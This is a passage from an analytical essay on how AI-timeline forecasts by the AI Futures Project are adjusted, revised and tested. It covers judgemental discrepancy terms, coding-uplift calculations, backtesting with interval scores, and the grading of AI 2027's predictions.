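Counting from the start of 2026, Lifland's median wait grew from about 4.9 years to 6.5, and his 90th percentile from about 36 years to 59. If the logarithm of the wait is roughly normal above the median, Δ multiplies the wait by about 1.3 on average, with a standard deviation of a factor of about two. He is therefore in effect claiming that the model's estimate of the wait is typically wrong by a factor of two and tends to be too short. The same Δ does not fit the early half of his distribution, where the 10th percentile is mid-2027.

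A formal version would have to connect Δ to something observable before the milestone arrives, because as it stands no new measurement can show that the adjustment is too large or too small. Suppose that the delay comes from a data shortage that cuts the growth of the time horizon from 3 doublings a year to 2.25. After one year, the two growth rates predict horizons that differ by 0.75 of a doubling. A measurement with a standard error of 0.54 that lands on the faster path would favour that path by a factor of only 2.6. After two years the factor would be 47, and the forecaster could drop most of the adjustment.

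The forecaster would also need to separate the causes. A data shortage is a known mechanism, so a developer could add it to the simulator with its own uncertain parameter. Unknown errors can't be modelled this way, and the forecaster has to explain why they would delay progress more often than speed it up. Lifland has one past case that supports this. For the period after the automated coder arrives, he adjusts in the other direction and forecasts somewhat faster progress than the model does, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research and production.

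In a Bayesian calibration, the forecaster states the discrepancy between the simulator and reality before fitting, because that discrepancy affects how far the data can move the parameters. Adding years to the finished forecast instead leaves the parameters fitted as if the simulator were correct.

The other forecasters adjusted differently. Kokotajlo moved the whole distribution back by a year in December and widened it in both directions. One of his reasons was private information that pointed towards earlier dates, and outsiders cannot check it. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, judged the model overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He would get about the same result by giving a weight of 11–14% to some unknown obstacle that delays the automated coder beyond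 2035. This is easier to examine than a shift in the median, because a reader can ask what the obstacle might be and whether its weight is reasonable.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Revisions give a rough idea of how large Δ should be. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the April 2025 model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the December model gave December 2031. The developers divide the five years approximately as follows:

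| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years came from measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from mechanisms the developers had left out or represented badly. For instance, the old model assumed that doubling the pace of software research would always double the growth of software efficiency, with no allowance for discoveries becoming harder to make.

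Lifland's later adjustment of about a year and a half looks modest compared with even the three years that came from missing or badly represented mechanisms. He adjusted less than he had in April because the newer model has had more testing. But comparing two versions by the same team reveals only the errors that the team has found. It misses faults that both versions share, such as relying on METR's tasks to represent real coding work.

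The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for the automated coder back toward earlier dates, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (These starting dates are slightly earlier than the ones the group gave in December.) New data had more influence this time. METR's larger suite and its results for new AI models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5.

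Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, which take about six months at his new rate and less if growth accelerates. The change is defensible because, if an AI model with a short measured horizon turns out to be very useful, a given horizon may represent more ability than he had thought. But Opus 4.6's test results had already helped to shorten his estimate of the doubling time, so this change needs separate evidence, such as how well the model does real work.

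The AI Futures Project's latest revision, in August 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed how the model produces them. The group had come to see the required horizon as a serious weakness, because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to anchor the model, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

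The simplest uplift calculation assumes that the gain above one grows exponentially. If U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide and D is the doubling time, the wait is:

D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, uplift would reach the required level in 21 months, in about May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the same doubling time would give 44 months, or about spring 2030. The uplift estimates come largely from surveys of AI company staff, so they may be too high, but researchers can measure uplift again every few months.

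All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people judged the parameters for each anchor and the same simulator, with the same projections of computing power, turned them into dates. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

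### Testing a forecast on hidden data

titotal's check is called a backcast, because it runs a model with present-day parameters into the past. It found a bug worth nine months, so it was well worth doing. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably warn against relying on it too heavily, since METR's record is one noisy trend joined together from three sets of tasks. A backcast also doesn't test forecasting, because the forecaster chose the parameters after seeing the record. A backtest does, by hiding part of the data:

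1. Choose a cut-off date and remove everything published after it, including later corrections to earlier measurements.
2. Fit the model to what remains.
3. Forecast each later measurement as a probability distribution that includes the uncertainty about the parameters, the discrepancy and the observation error.
4. Compare the outcomes with the forecasts, then repeat with other cut-offs.

Checking how often the outcomes fall inside the stated intervals is not enough, because a forecaster could achieve high coverage with uselessly wide ones. A good score therefore also penalises width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, a standard choice is:

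score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval from 8.5 to 10.5 for a log2 horizon, and another gives 9.3 to 9.9. If the measured value is 9.5, their scores are 2.0 and 0.6. If it is 9.0, which falls outside the narrower interval, the scores are 2.0 and 3.6. Comparing each score with that of a straight line fitted to the same data would show whether the more complicated model's extra parameters improved its forecast.

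Backtests are less convincing for models with parameters set by judgement, because someone who sets a prior today for a forecast from 2023 cannot forget what happened in 2024 and 2025. Adjustments made by judgement are even harder to reconstruct. Predictions published in advance avoid this problem, and AI 2027 contained many of them.

### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It expressed each quantitative result as a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was roughly 65%, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

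The overall figure depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66% depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is sensible because most of the group's uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, but it would have been better to fix the weights before the results came in.

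A pace converts into a date by stretching the time since the scenario's publication:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

If the scenario has full coding automation at the start of 2027, a pace of 84% moves it to spring 2027, 65% to the end of 2027, and 58% to spring 2028. The choice of average changes the date by about a year. The formula also holds the pace constant. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027 through mid-2029 to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

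Single predictions can be just as sensitive to the grader's choices. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Its authors counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best result, which is 19% of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, credited the same AI model with 80%, or 62% of the gain.

For time horizons, the grade depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. Measured 80% horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had circulated on a graph. titotal had pointed out that the model did not generate that curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that the program used for the curve had also mistakenly made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead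 of each doubling of the horizon. A forecaster who wants a fair test should save the exact numerical forecast, and the code that produced it, on the day of publication.

By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90%, but it had also dropped the oldest predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, among which SWE-bench Verified had been one of the clearest misses. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions.

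A forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about when an automated coder will arrive, because checking the scores does not test the assumed link between the benchmark and that milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks reflect progress towards human-level AI.

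### How many tests one record contains

Even a perfect backtest on METR's time horizons would provide few independent results. A three-year test period contains only three one-year forecasts that don't overlap. Starting a new forecast each month would give 25, but neighbouring forecasts would share 11 of their 12 months, so one unexpected jump in capability would affect many of them. Including several AI models released in the same month would add little independent evidence, because they share both the state of the technology and the errors of the task suite.

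It is hard to tell good intervals from bad ones with only three results. The chance that all three outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals is 51% if the intervals have the right width, and still 12.5% if they are so narrow that they contain the outcome only half the time. Telling a true coverage of 80% from one of 60% fairly reliably takes about 30 independent forecasts, or 30 years of one-year forecasts from a single series.

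Farmer and Lafond avoided this problem by testing one method on 53 technologies. AI forecasters can combine benchmarks, revenue and computing power in the same way, but these all tend to rise and fall with investment in AI, so 15 predictions about the same nine months amount to far fewer than 15 independent tests. Shorter forecasts produce results faster, but those results provide little evidence about acceleration or automation because the competing models differ most several years ahead.

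Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the automated coder could arrive late without counting against the forecast.

Judgemental adjustments are easier to test than the models themselves if forecasters publish both the model's output and the adjusted forecast for the same near-term measurements. Both forecasts are then scored against the same outcomes, with the same measurement errors, so much of the noise cancels in the comparison. The group has often published both for its milestone dates, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. If Lifland also applied his allowance for data shortages to a forecast of next year's time horizon or coding uplift, he could begin to find out within a year whether it helps.
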